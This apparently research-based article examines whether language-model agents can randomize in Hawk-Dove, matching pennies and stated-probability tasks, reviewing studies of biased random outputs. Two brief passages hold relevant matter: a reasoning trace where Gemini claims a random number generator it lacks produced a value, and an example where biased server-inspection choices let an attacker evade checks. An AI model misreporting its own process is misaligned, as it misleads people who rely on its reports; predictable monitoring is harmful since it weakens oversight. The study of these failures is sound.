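# Can language-model agents randomize in Hawk-Dove and other conflict games?

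## What does the Hawk-Dove game predict, and what would count as randomizing?

The Hawk-Dove game models a conflict between two parties over a resource. Each party either fights for it (Hawk) or gives way if the other one fights (Dove). The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the game in 1973 in a study of animal conflict, and political scientists and economists call the same structure Chicken. When the harm from losing a fight is greater than the value of the resource, evolutionary game theory predicts a mixture of fighting and yielding, with a rate of fighting that depends only on those two values.

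Researchers now test how language-model agents, programs in which a language model makes the decisions, play games of this kind. They measure how often the agent fights (its Hawk rate) and compare that rate with the predicted mixture. Interpreting the comparison requires knowing what the prediction covers and what an agent would have to do to follow it, both of which are more complicated than the formula suggests.

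### The payoffs

Let V be the value of the resource and C the cost of losing a fight. Two Hawks fight until one gets hurt. Each has an even chance of winning, so each averages (V − C)/2. A Hawk that meets a Dove takes the whole V and the Dove gets nothing. Two Doves either split the resource or compete for it by display with equal chances of winning, so each averages V/2. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) give this version of the game in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, but call the actions "escalate" and "display" and write D for the cost of injury.

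With V = 2 and C = 5, which will serve as the example from here on, the payoffs are these (the row player's comes first):

| | Other plays Hawk | Other plays Dove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Plays Hawk** | −1.5, −1.5 | 2, 0 |
| **Plays Dove** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A player does better by yielding to a Hawk (0 rather than −1.5) and fighting a Dove (2 rather than 1). So the game has two Nash equilibria in pure strategies, meaning without randomizing. In one, the first player fights and the second yields, and in the other they swap roles. These are Nash equilibria because neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) states that Hawk-Dove has no pure equilibria, but that is true only of symmetric ones, where both players do the same thing.

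Chicken and Snowdrift rank their four payoffs in the same order as Hawk-Dove. In Chicken, two drivers head for each other. Each would most like to go straight while the other swerves, then for both to swerve, then to be the only one who swerves, and would least like to crash. In Snowdrift, two drivers are stuck behind a blocked road, and each wants the other to shovel but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. The mixing probability depends on the sizes of the payoffs, so V/C does not carry over to a Chicken table with arbitrary numbers. For instance, the survey *Elements of Game Theory* (2015) uses payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 for Chicken, and with those payoffs each driver goes straight half the time in the mixed equilibrium.

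### Where the 0.4 comes from

The pure equilibria require one player to play Hawk and the other Dove. Strangers with nothing to distinguish them have no way to settle who plays which, and in a large population of interchangeable players, everyone has to use the same strategy.

Suppose, then, that everyone in the population plays Hawk with probability p. A player who fights earns p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V on average, and a player who yields earns (1 − p)V/2. Subtract the second expression from the first and the advantage of fighting comes to (V − Cp)/2, the same payoff gap that Sun and Guo (2026), in *State-Robust Nash Predictions in Population Games*, write down for Hawk-Dove. It shrinks as fighting becomes more common and reaches zero at p = V/C. In the example the gap is 1 − 2.5p, which vanishes at p = 0.4, and at that point Hawks and Doves both earn 0.6. (If V exceeds C the gap stays positive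 whatever p is, and everyone should always fight.)

Equal payoffs make 0.4 an equilibrium, but they don't guarantee that it is stable. A strategy is evolutionarily stable (an ESS) if a population that plays it can resist any rare alternative. Under Maynard Smith's definition, the established strategy resists an alternative if it earns more against itself than the alternative earns against it. If those payoffs are equal, it must earn more against the alternative than the alternative earns against itself. In Hawk-Dove, every strategy earns the same against the equilibrium mix, so the mix's stability depends entirely on this second condition.

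Call the equilibrium probability p* and let a rival strategy fight with probability q. In a population that plays q, fighting has an advantage of (V − Cq)/2 over yielding. A player who uses p* in place of q fights more often by p* − q, and so gains (p* − q) times that advantage. Since V = Cp*, the advantage equals C(p* − q)/2, and the whole gain is

C(p* − q)²/2.

The square is positive whenever q differs from p*, so p* beats every other q in a population of q-players. In the example, someone who fights 40 percent of the time earns 0.9 more than the others in a population of pure Hawks, and 0.4 more in a population of pure Doves. The advantage is very small near the equilibrium, at 0.025, or one eightieth of the prize, in a population that fights half the time. The theory therefore gives a strong reason against a Hawk rate of 100 percent but hardly any against a rate of 50 percent.

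The derivation also assumes that the players cannot see a difference between themselves. Maynard Smith and Parker consider contests with a visible but irrelevant difference, such as who found the resource first. The mixed strategy is then no longer an ESS, and two conventions replace it: "fight if you came first, yield if you came second", and the reverse. Under either convention nobody gets hurt, and a player who is in each role half the time averages 1, compared with 0.6 under the mixed strategy. A prompt that tells one agent it arrived first, or even that it is Player 1, may well supply such a cue, and V/C would then no longer be the obvious benchmark.

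### Why no individual gains by mixing

Against a population at the ESS, Hawk and Dove each earn 0.6, and so does every mixture of the two. An agent in that population therefore loses nothing by always fighting or always yielding. The population as a whole must mix at 0.4, but no single member earns more by doing so.

Sun and Guo point out that mixing is a best response only when opponents fight at exactly the equilibrium rate, V/C, which is 40 percent here. If opponents fight 45 percent of the time, yielding is strictly better (by 0.125), and if they fight 35 percent of the time, fighting is strictly better by the same amount. An agent that expects any rate other than V/C therefore has a pure best reply. An agent that always plays Dove might be unable to mix, or it might expect opponents to fight slightly more often than V/C. These explanations can't be distinguished from the Hawk rate alone.

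Matching pennies, the standard example of a game that calls for mixing, differs from Hawk-Dove here. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they don't. In the only equilibrium, both choose heads with probability one half and average 0. A predictable player can do worse. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024) notes that a player who must commit to heads or tails in view of the opponent always gets −1.

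In Hawk-Dove, being predictable can hurt or help a player, depending on the move the opponent expects. A player known to always yield gets 0, which is worse than the 0.6 from the mixed equilibrium. A player known to always fight gets 2, the best payoff in the table, because a sensible opponent yields. *Elements of Game Theory* likewise argues that in Chicken, a player who convincingly commits to not swerving wins against any rational opponent.

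This contrast follows from a general theorem in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (Leonardos and Melolidakis, 2016). The theorem concerns equilibria where both players mix over all their actions. Outside degenerate cases, a player can earn strictly more by openly committing to some strategy first than by playing such an equilibrium, unless the equilibrium mix is also the player's safest strategy, the one with the highest guaranteed payoff. In matching pennies, the half-and-half mix is the safest strategy because it guarantees 0 and no strategy guarantees more. The 40 percent mix in Hawk-Dove is not the safest, since it loses 0.6 on average against a Hawk, while always yielding never earns less than 0.

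Committing to fight is an advantage only if the opponent knows about the commitment and responds to it, and neither can happen in a single anonymous encounter. If two committed fighters meet, each gets −1.5. This could well happen with language models, since both players may be copies of one model with the same habits.

The two games differ more when they are repeated. In *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (2011), Budinich and Fortnow proved that players of matching pennies need about one coin flip per round. If both have fewer, no exact equilibrium exists, and how close they can come to one depends on how many flips they lack. In *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015), Hubáček, Naor and Ullman extended the result to all two-player zero-sum games. They also found a large class of games in which the randomness players need does not grow with the number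 of rounds. Hawk-Dove is in that class, and two players who meet repeatedly need no randomness at all. They can alternate, with one fighting while the other yields, which is an equilibrium and gives each an average payoff of 1 per round.

So failing to mix hurts a player in matching pennies, but in Hawk-Dove it may do no harm or even help. Evidence from both kinds of game helps show whether models *can* mix, but Hawk-Dove is a much weaker test of whether a model *should* have mixed.

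### How a language model arrives at a choice

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model draws one token according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature makes the probabilities more or less even before the draw. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token.

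Token sampling seems to provide what a mixed strategy needs. If the prompt asks for a one-word answer and the model puts 40 percent on the token "Hawk" and 60 percent on "Dove", a single draw plays the ESS of the example exactly. The economist Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, remarks that language models seem at first glance well suited to the task for this reason. Token sampling allows mixing, but whether a model mixes correctly depends on how close its probabilities for the two words are to those of the ESS.

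Most current models can also write out many tokens of reasoning before they state a choice. Each token depends on all the text before it, so once the reasoning has reached a sentence like "so the safer option is to yield", nearly all of the probability for the final answer will usually be on Dove. Any randomness in the choice then comes mainly from the earlier sampling, which affected which argument the model wrote. A reasoning model's Hawk rate is therefore the share of its arguments that end in Hawk. That share could be 40 percent, but there is no particular reason why it should be, even if every argument computes V/C correctly.

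Whether the draws are independent also depends on whether earlier choices stay in the conversation. When every decision starts in a fresh conversation with the same prompt and settings, as in Foster's main experiments, no earlier choice can influence a later one, so the experiment's design makes the draws independent. An agent in a repeated game normally has the earlier rounds in its conversation, and each new choice can react to them.

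### What randomizing may require

"Genuinely randomize" can mean any of several things, and a model can do some of them without doing the others.

Over many decisions, the agent should play Hawk at **the right frequency**, about 40 percent of the time. This is the easiest property to measure, but it takes many trials. Even in 100 independent decisions at a true rate of 0.4, chance would commonly produce anything from about 30 to 50 Hawks. The frequency also has to be measured for one agent on one fixed prompt. If a model always picks the action listed first, and half the prompts list Hawk first, it will play Hawk in exactly 50 percent of the pooled decisions without ever randomizing.

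Randomizing requires each decision to be independent of the others. An agent that repeats the cycle Hawk, Dove, Dove, Hawk, Dove forever has a Hawk rate of exactly 40 percent, but its choices are not random. People often depart from independence in less obvious ways, as they tend to switch too often or even out their counts. Among blocks of ten independent decisions at a Hawk rate of 0.4, only about a quarter should contain exactly four Hawks, so an agent that produces four in every block is not deciding independently.

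Studies of human players show that people can get the frequencies right without making each choice independent of the last. In *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) analysed nearly half a million serves from more than 3,000 professional tennis matches. In equilibrium, a server should win equally often with serves to the left and to the right, and the direction of one serve should not depend on the one before. Men's win rates fitted the theory closely enough that even a sample this large gave no grounds for rejecting it. But the sequence of directions was not random for men or women, though higher-ranked men came closer to independence than lower-ranked men. Students in laboratory games usually fail both tests. Independence is a severe standard for a language model, since even top professionals miss it and it would be odd to say that they cannot mix.

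**Unpredictability to an opponent.** An agent randomizes in this sense if an opponent cannot predict its next choice, and that depends on what the opponent knows. A choice that looks random to a stranger may be quite predictable to an opponent who can run the same prompt on the same model a hundred times. If the model answers Hawk in 97 of those runs, the opponent can expect Hawk in the game.

Game theorists have long disagreed about whether a mixed strategy describes a player's own randomizing or the opponent's uncertainty. In the older view, from von Neumann and Morgenstern, players randomize deliberately to conceal what they will do. In a later view, from John Harsanyi, a player may have definite reasons for each choice, and the probabilities describe only the opponent's uncertainty about those reasons. Reny and Robson, in *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, treat an equilibrium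 mix as partly deliberate randomization and partly the opponent's uncertainty. If the opponent's uncertainty is enough, an agent may satisfy the theory without randomizing.

**Control over the probabilities.** The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evolutionary Game Theory* describe a player with a mixed strategy as someone who assigns a probability to each action and then uses a randomization device to choose. An agent with this control should lower its Hawk rate from 0.4 to 0.2 if the cost of losing rises from 5 to 10, and change it to 0.7 if a user asks for 70 percent. If a model's answers split 40 to 60 for one wording of the game and stay there when V and C change, the original match with the formula was a coincidence. Most people seem to mean this control when they ask whether a model "genuinely" randomizes. Token sampling makes the output vary, but it doesn't adjust the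 probabilities to fit the game or the user's request.

Foster divides mixing into two steps, selecting a mixed strategy and then implementing it, which helps sort failures. To separate the steps, Foster uses a game in which models must find the probabilities themselves and a task with no opponent or prizes, in which the prompt states the probabilities and the model only has to make choices that follow them. In the running example, an agent that settles on 50 percent and then tosses a fair coin has failed at selection. If it correctly works out 40 percent but then plays Dove every time because Dove is likelier, it has failed at implementation.

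Selecting the right mix is harder than it looks, because in a mixed equilibrium each player's probabilities depend on the other player's payoffs. The standard Hawk-Dove game obscures this because V and C are the same for both players. Suppose instead that the resource is worth 4 to one player and still 2 to the other, with C = 5 for each. In the mixed equilibrium, the player with more to gain still fights 40 percent of the time, because that rate leaves the opponent indifferent. The opponent now fights 80 percent of the time. Almost anyone's first instinct would be to fight harder for the bigger prize, and an agent with that instinct will select the wrong mix even if it can randomize accurately.

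### Why pseudo-random numbers are good enough

Randomizing in this sense does not require physical randomness. The draws behind a language model's tokens normally come from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm that expands a short starting number, the seed, into a long sequence. Anyone who has the seed and the algorithm can reproduce the sequence, so one might object that the process is deterministic and cannot count as randomizing.

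A pseudo-random generator can count as randomizing for the purposes of game theory, provided the generator is good and the seed stays secret. Cryptographers call a generator pseudo-random if no efficient procedure can predict its next bit from the earlier bits with any useful advantage over guessing. Hubáček and colleagues explain that in repeated games, a short random seed can therefore replace a fresh coin flip in every round, as long as the opponent has to compute in a reasonable time. Such an opponent cannot tell the sequence from coin flips, and so can do no better against it than against coin flips. An opponent with unlimited computing power could work back to the seed and exploit it. The result also assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they do, but much of modern cryptography depends on the same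 assumption.

The source of randomness is therefore rarely the problem with a language model's draws. If a model chooses between two moves at odds of 97 to 3, using a quantum device to make the draw would leave those odds unchanged.

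## How random are the numbers and choices that language models produce on request?

A model's probability of giving each possible answer is easiest to measure outside a game. Researchers ask for a random number, a coin flip or a choice with a stated probability, repeat the request many times, and compare the answers with what chance would produce. With no opponent and no prize, the model has no strategy to select, so these tests measure only how well it randomizes.

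### Random numbers and coin flips

Hopkins, Renda and Carbin ran some of the first tests in 2023. According to *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026), they established that language models do not give uniform output when asked for random numbers and cannot reproduce a requested distribution. In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024) asked several models to flip a coin. Llama 3 answered heads in all 660 flips at temperatures from 0 to 1, and GPT-4 answered heads in 89 percent of its fair-coin flips at temperature 1.

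Newer models that reason before they answer do little better. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini and Qwen models for one random value per call, with 1,024 independent calls for each distribution. They ran goodness-of-fit tests, which give the probability that a truly random source would deviate at least as far from the target. For the digits 0 to 9, that probability was below 10⁻²³⁴ for all four models in the main comparison. The models favored a few numbers, such as 7 and 42, or the middle of the range.

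A tiny p-value is strong evidence of bias but doesn't show how large the bias is, because with 1,024 draws even a mild bias can produce one. These biases are large, though. Gu and colleagues also told models to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose one of the same two servers in 99.7 percent of calls. An attacker who targeted the least inspected server would get through 99.9 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent if the choice were uniform.

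Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, got similar figures from GPT-4o with 200 calls per request. Asked for a number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78 percent of calls. It gave 7 in 97 percent of calls for a number from 1 to 10, and heads in 85 percent of calls for a coin flip. When the prompt ruled out 42, the model avoided it but gave 37 in 52 percent of calls. Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, found the same problem in text. They asked six recent models for strings of random characters, and none used the 95 available characters evenly. Kimi-K2.5 used only 29 of them.

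How often a model gives each answer depends on both the model and the software that draws its tokens. Ansari separated the two by computing the exact probability of each answer in models with public weights. Bias was measured as total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to other answers to make them all equally likely (0 means perfectly uniform). A common setting that cuts off unlikely tokens typically added only 0.035 to this distance, so nearly all of the bias comes from the model's own probabilities. In the most extreme case, Gemma 3 4B put practically all its probability on 17 when asked to complete "Answer:" with a random number from 1 to 30.

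People also favor 7. Ansari cites surveys in which 28.4 percent of 1,770 people chose it when asked for the first number from 0 to 9 that came to mind. This figure measures something different from GPT-4o's, because it pools one answer from each person. People look far more random than GPT-4o on this comparison, but the surveys don't show that any one person would vary the answer if asked again.

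### Choosing with a stated probability

In the running example, an agent has to play Hawk 40 percent of the time, so it needs unequal odds. When the odds are unequal, models fail by nearly always choosing the likelier option.

In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked eight models to answer 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and made 100 independent calls for each value of p. The share of 1s stayed near zero until p reached 50 percent and then jumped to nearly 100 percent, instead of rising steadily with p as the instruction required. At p = 45 percent, 2 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were 1.

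The same thing happened at 40 percent in a practical problem. A researcher has matched 1,000 fragments of RNA to gene A and 1,500 to gene B, and the model must assign one more fragment that fits both equally well. The totals should reflect how active each gene is. All five models that Yang and Zhang tested worked out that they should answer A 40 percent of the time, but then almost never answered A. A model that did the same in Hawk-Dove, when it should play Hawk 40 percent of the time, would almost always play Dove.

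Foster's stated-probability task controls for more. The prompt offers two letters, names one of them, and gives the probability of choosing it, which takes nine values from 1 to 99 percent. Foster used three pairs of letters, and varied which letter had the stated probability and which came first. That makes 12 variants of the prompt for each probability. Each of three open-weight models answered every variant 40 times, and each of three commercial models answered it 10 times. When the models reasoned first, they chose the named letter in these percentages of replies:

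| Model | Target 10% | Target 33% | Target 50% | Target 67% | Target 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 63 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0 | 3 | 84 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 0 | 51 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 0 | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0 | 0 | 77 | 100 | 100 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 2 | 4 | 90 | 99 | 100 |

When the prompt asked for unequal probabilities, four of the six models never chose the less likely letter, whether its target was 10 percent or a third. Luna chose it in 6 of 960 replies, while following the requested probabilities would have produced about 166.

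Foster could switch reasoning off in the open-weight models. Gemma 4 always chose the likelier letter with or without reasoning, but reasoning made the other two much more predictable. Nemotron chose the less likely letter in 1,450 of 3,840 immediate answers and in only 46 after reasoning. Qwen3.8's average error rose from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points with reasoning. Nemotron's fell from 29.8 to 18.7 points because its immediate answers had matched the requested probabilities so poorly. Without reasoning, it chose the named letter 56 percent of the time even when the prompt asked for 1 percent.

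Qwen3.8's immediate answers were the closest any model came to mixing. The model chose the named letter in 31 percent of replies when the target was a third, but still in 18 percent when the target was 1 percent. Testing only the first target would have wrongly suggested that it could follow a stated probability.

People tend to make the opposite mistake. As Foster notes, they often choose options in proportion to the probabilities, a habit called probability matching. This costs them money in experiments that pay for correct guesses, where they should always pick the likelier outcome, but it would have been exactly right in this task.

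### Labels and listing order

When both options have a probability of 50 percent, details of the prompt that should be irrelevant can decide the choice. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the named letter 35 percent of the time when that letter came first in the prompt and 67 percent when it came second. Its overall share in the table, 51 percent, is close to one half only because Foster used each order equally often. Order had a larger effect on Gemma 4, which chose the named letter 45 percent of the time when it came first and 95 percent when it came second.

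Gu and colleagues found a similar effect with a list of video game commands. When the list read "left, right, up, down, fire", the model mostly chose "up". When they changed it to "up, down, left, right, fire", the model's choices shifted to "left" and "right". The third command was "up" in the first list and "left" in the second, so position seems to have mattered more than the word.

The wording of the options can also affect which one a model chooses. Yang and Zhang tested 11 pairs of words, assigning each word a probability of 50 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly favoured "sun" over "moon", while Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favoured "moon". But when the probability of the first word was lowered to 49 percent, Gemini no longer chose it in any of the 11 pairs. A stated probability therefore usually overrides the wording unless the options are tied, although Nemotron's immediate answers were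 an exception. A Hawk-Dove prompt normally states no probability, so nothing in it would similarly override a preference for the word "Dove" or for the first option.

### Dependence on earlier choices

All of these tests used a fresh conversation for every choice. Foster also had each model make ten decisions in a row with the same stated probability, and listed its earlier choices in the prompt.

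At a target of 50 percent, the list largely corrected the frequencies. It moved Luna's share of the named letter from 94 to 55 percent and Gemma 4's from 74 to 50 percent. But the models got there by alternating. Five of the six switched letters in 80 to 99 percent of consecutive decisions, whereas independent choices would switch half the time. An opponent could predict most of their choices by assuming that they would do the opposite of what they had just done. (Nemotron switched 41 percent of the time, and its share stayed at 65 percent.)

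The totals were also too even. All 48 of Gemma 4's runs contained exactly five of each letter, as did 46 of Qwen3.8's 48. Independent draws would almost never produce this. Of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely sequences of ten fair coin flips, 252 have five heads, so the chance of an even split is about 24.6 percent, and 48 runs should contain about 12 of them. The chance of getting 48 out of 48 is 0.246⁴⁸, roughly 1 in 10²⁹. If every run ends with five of each letter, anyone who has seen the first nine choices can predict the tenth.

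Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 also filled quotas when the targets were unequal. When the target was a third, 44 of Gemma 4's 48 runs and 41 of Qwen3.8's contained the named letter exactly three times, while chance would give about 12. The other four models still chose the likelier letter nearly every time, even when shown the list. Foster's prompt said that every decision used the same stated probabilities, but it did not say that the decisions should be independent. Showing the list may also have led the models to even out their counts.

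Yang and Zhang's results suggest that this correction comes from the later choices in a reply. When they asked for several choices in a single reply, the first was as one-sided as a choice made in a separate call. When they asked for ten choices, each with a 15 percent chance of being a 1, most models usually produced exactly one 1, which independent draws would do in only about 35 percent of replies.

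The dependence between draws can be harder to see when there are more options. Gu and colleagues measured it by autocorrelation, the correlation between each draw and the ones before it, which should be close to zero for independent draws. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was given all its previous digits, its output was fairly uniform overall, but each digit tended to land away from the recent ones. When it was given only the last digit, the dependence was much stronger, and the model alternated between 7 and either 1 or 2. Some replies containing a whole batch of numbers repeated the same pattern every ten numbers.

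Good results from batches, where a model generates many samples in one call, should be interpreted with care. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) reports that 10 of 11 models passed none of its tests when each sample came from a separate call. The models had modest success in batches, which the paper attributes to their adjusting later numbers based on earlier ones. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) reports that some models' samples matched the target distribution more closely than a true random sampler's did, and counts this as a strength. For a player who needs to be unpredictable, it is a warning sign, because real random samples deviate from the target by chance.

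People have the same weakness in a milder form. When they make up coin flips, they switch between heads and tails about 60 percent of the time, and over 80 percent of their sequences start with heads. Van Koevering and Kleinberg found that even at high temperatures, most models averaged around five switches in eight flips, compared with 3.5 by chance. That is about 70 percent of the seven possible switches. They also fitted a simple statistical model that predicted each flip from the previous seven, and it predicted most language models' flips better than researchers have managed to predict people's.

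People also avoid repeating numbers, and so do models after alignment training, which makes them helpful and safe. West and Potts (*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, 2025) asked for ten random integers from 0 to 10. The aligned versions of Llama 3.1 most often gave ten different numbers. A random source would do that about once in 650 tries and most often produce three repeats.

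### Where the bias comes from

Gu and colleagues suggest that models favour 7 and 42 because those numbers appear so often in their training data. That is plausible for favourite numbers. West and Potts found that 7 was already Llama 3.1's most common answer before any alignment training, though by a much smaller margin than after it.

Training data explains the coin flips poorly, however. Van Koevering and Kleinberg searched 500,000 documents from a large collection of web pages and 500,000 from Wikipedia, and found no written-out sequences of ten or more flips. They found 13 on a statistics forum. Where the letters H and T appeared together, H was usually followed by another H, which is the opposite of what the models do. The models seem to have learned some general notion of what randomness looks like rather than copied examples. Word frequency in the training data also could not explain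 why the share of 1s jumps from nearly zero to nearly 100 percent when the stated probability passes one half.

The evidence that post-training makes answers less uniform is much stronger. A base model has learned only to predict text, and post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and give answers that people approve of or that pass automatic checks. Ansari compared 15 base models with their instruction-tuned versions, and the tuned version was less uniform in every pair. Gu and colleagues prompted models for a digit with reasoning switched off and measured the probabilities of the first token. Qwen3-8B put 66 percent on one digit and 31 percent on another, while its base version gave each digit between 5 and 14 percent.

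Base and tuned models are hard to compare partly because base models usually need a different kind of prompt, with worked examples instead of an instruction. Jang and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the prompt fixed and changing the weights. In steps, they added the difference between a tuned model's weights and its base model's weights to the base model. The larger the share they added, the further the model's answers strayed from the target. Further training alone did not explain this, since a version of Qwen2.5 further trained on large amounts of code sampled slightly better than the base model.

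Yang and Zhang attribute models' poor randomization to reinforcement learning on questions with one correct answer. This is probably part of the cause, but it can't be all of it, because most of the increase in OLMo 2's distance from the target distribution came before reinforcement learning. Its developers released the model at every stage of training, and Jang and colleagues measured the total variation distance at each one. It was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on preferences between answers, and 0.44 after reinforcement learning with checkable answers.

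Jang and colleagues argue that rewards for single answers favour a model that gives its best answer every time. They propose rewarding groups of answers instead, but have not tested this. Their comparisons also cover only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The base models were not good samplers either, since all three failed on both targets with five unequal options.

GPT-4o's responses to stated probabilities fit their argument. The model behaved as though the larger number identified the correct answer. When told to answer A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, it answered A in all 200 calls, and when the percentages were swapped, it answered B in all 200. Without any instruction about probabilities, the model's odds in favour of its preferred answer were about 665 to 1. The instruction to mix answers raised them to roughly 2.5 million to 1.

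GPT-4o had the relevant knowledge. When Jang and colleagues asked it to write down the probabilities or list 20 sample answers, the result was within 0.03 of the target on average, compared with 0.52 for single answers. That test was easy because the prompt gave the target. In a harder test based on public opinion surveys, the model had to know how Americans answer. Its estimates of the overall distribution were off by 0.22, and its answers when playing one respondent at a time were off by 0.46.

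Reasoning is a third possible source of bias, because a model can commit itself to an answer before it gives one. It can't be the underlying cause, since Gemma 4 was just as one-sided without reasoning, and Qwen3-8B without reasoning gave 42 every time Gu and colleagues asked for a number from 1 to 100. But reasoning doesn't make the answers random either. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) reproduces a trace in which DeepSeek-R1 went through more than 30 candidate numbers, and considered using the time, a phone number and counting on its fingers, before it settled on one. In a trace that Gu and colleagues print, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that its random number generator had produced a 3, although it had no such generator, and then answered 8.

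In two studies, language models that imagined a random draw did not follow the stated odds. Foster searched Gemma 4's reasoning for phrases that describe the result of an imagined draw, and found them in about 65 percent of replies. If those draws had followed the stated odds, the less likely letter would have come up hundreds of times, but it never did. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o write a random number between 0 and 1 in its reasoning, then use that number to choose A with probability 0.7. The numbers it wrote all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always chose A.

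## Do models mix when a game calls for it?

In a game, players must choose their own probabilities, so a wrong frequency can come from choosing the wrong probabilities (selection) or from failing to follow the chosen ones (implementation). Foster's main experiment uses a version of matching pennies that helps distinguish these errors.

### Matching pennies with one large prize

The economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt gave this game to human subjects in 2001. One player, Row, picks Top or Bottom, and the other, Column, picks Left or Right. Row wants to match (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right) and Column wants to mismatch. Every prize is either a base amount or twice that amount, except that Row gets k times the base amount for matching on Top and Left. With a base of $10 and k = 8, the prizes in dollars are these (Row's comes first):

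| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Row plays Top** | 80, 10 | 10, 20 |
| **Row plays Bottom** | 10, 20 | 20, 10 |

In equilibrium, each player's mix has to leave the other player indifferent between their two moves. If Row plays Top with probability t, Column averages 20 − 10t from Left and 10 + 10t from Right. These are equal when t is one half. Neither average depends on Row's $80, so Row should play Top half the time no matter how large that prize is.

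Column's mix does depend on the $80. If Column plays Left with probability q, Row averages 10 + 70q from Top and 20 − 10q from Bottom, which are equal at q = 1/8. Column has to play Left this rarely so that Row does no better on average by trying for the $80. For other values of k, q = 1/k.

Raising Row's prize should therefore change only Column's behaviour. If Row plays Top more often as the prize grows, it is responding to its own payoffs and has chosen the wrong mix.

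Foster gave the game to six models in both roles, with k at 2, 4 and 8. The prompt described a single simultaneous choice against "another participant", used neutral letters for the actions, and said nothing about randomizing. The models had no tool for drawing random numbers. When they reasoned before answering, they chose Top (as Row) and Left (as Column) in these percentages of replies:

| Model | Top, k = 4 | Top, k = 8 | Left, k = 4 | Left, k = 8 |
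| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Equilibrium* | 50 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 19.4 | 16.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.8 | 97.5 | 33.6 | 23.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 63.9 | 98.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.8 | 99.7 | 16.2 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.4 | 99.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 97.2 | 96.9 | 47.4 | 46.9 |

At k = 8, all six models chose Top in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies, although in equilibrium they would choose it 50 percent of the time. Goeree and Holt's subjects chose it 96 percent of the time. That figure combines single choices from different people, whereas Foster could give the same model the same prompt repeatedly. Across k = 4 and k = 8, Gemma 4 chose Top in all 40 replies for 65 of the 72 versions of the prompt.

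The models may match people closely partly because they recall the experiment. With a base prize of $100, Gemini, playing Row, named Goeree or Holt in its reasoning summary or reply 42 percent of the time at k = 4 and 27 percent at k = 8. Haiku, Luna and Gemma 4 never mentioned them and chose Top just as often, so recall can't be the main explanation. The three commercial models (Haiku, Luna and Gemini Flash) are the smaller ones in their families, and the larger ones might play differently.

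As Column, Haiku and Gemma 4 played Left about as often at k = 4 as at k = 8, although the equilibrium rate is twice as high at k = 4. Their rates at k = 8 were within about four points of equilibrium, but this is little evidence that they can follow an equilibrium, since they didn't adjust when it changed.

At k = 2 the game is ordinary, symmetric matching pennies, and every model's overall share was within about two points of the required 50 percent, but this was an artefact of the order in which the prompts listed the actions. In all 1,440 of its replies as Row, Gemma 4 chose the action listed first, and the commercial models did so in 348 to 355 of 360. Foster had listed each action first in half of the prompts, so the shares averaged out to about half.

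### Computing the mix and then picking one action

These models usually got the theory right. Foster read 68 replies from the games with k = 4 and k = 8. All 28 from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 worked out the mixed equilibrium correctly, and 17 of 20 from Haiku as Column stated the right mix. Each reply then argued for a single action. In one, Gemma 4 wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, continued "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top. Foster also cites a 2025 study by Alonso Silva in which models could state the equilibria of matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors but failed to play them.

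In its arguments as Row, Qwen3.8 usually treated Left and Right as equally likely. On that assumption, Top averages $45 in the table of prizes above and Bottom only $15. In most of its replies as Row, Gemini predicted that Column would play Left with probability greater than 1/k, which also makes Top the better choice. These are failures of selection, because the model replaced the equilibrium mix with a best reply to a guess about the opponent.

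In many replies as Column, models made the same kind of error in reverse, predicting that Row would choose Top for the large prize and choosing Right in response. But in nine of the ten replies where Haiku chose Right, it gave a different reason, that the equilibrium puts more weight on Right. This is a failure of implementation, because Haiku had the right probabilities but chose the more likely action instead of randomizing, as it also did when a prompt stated the probabilities.

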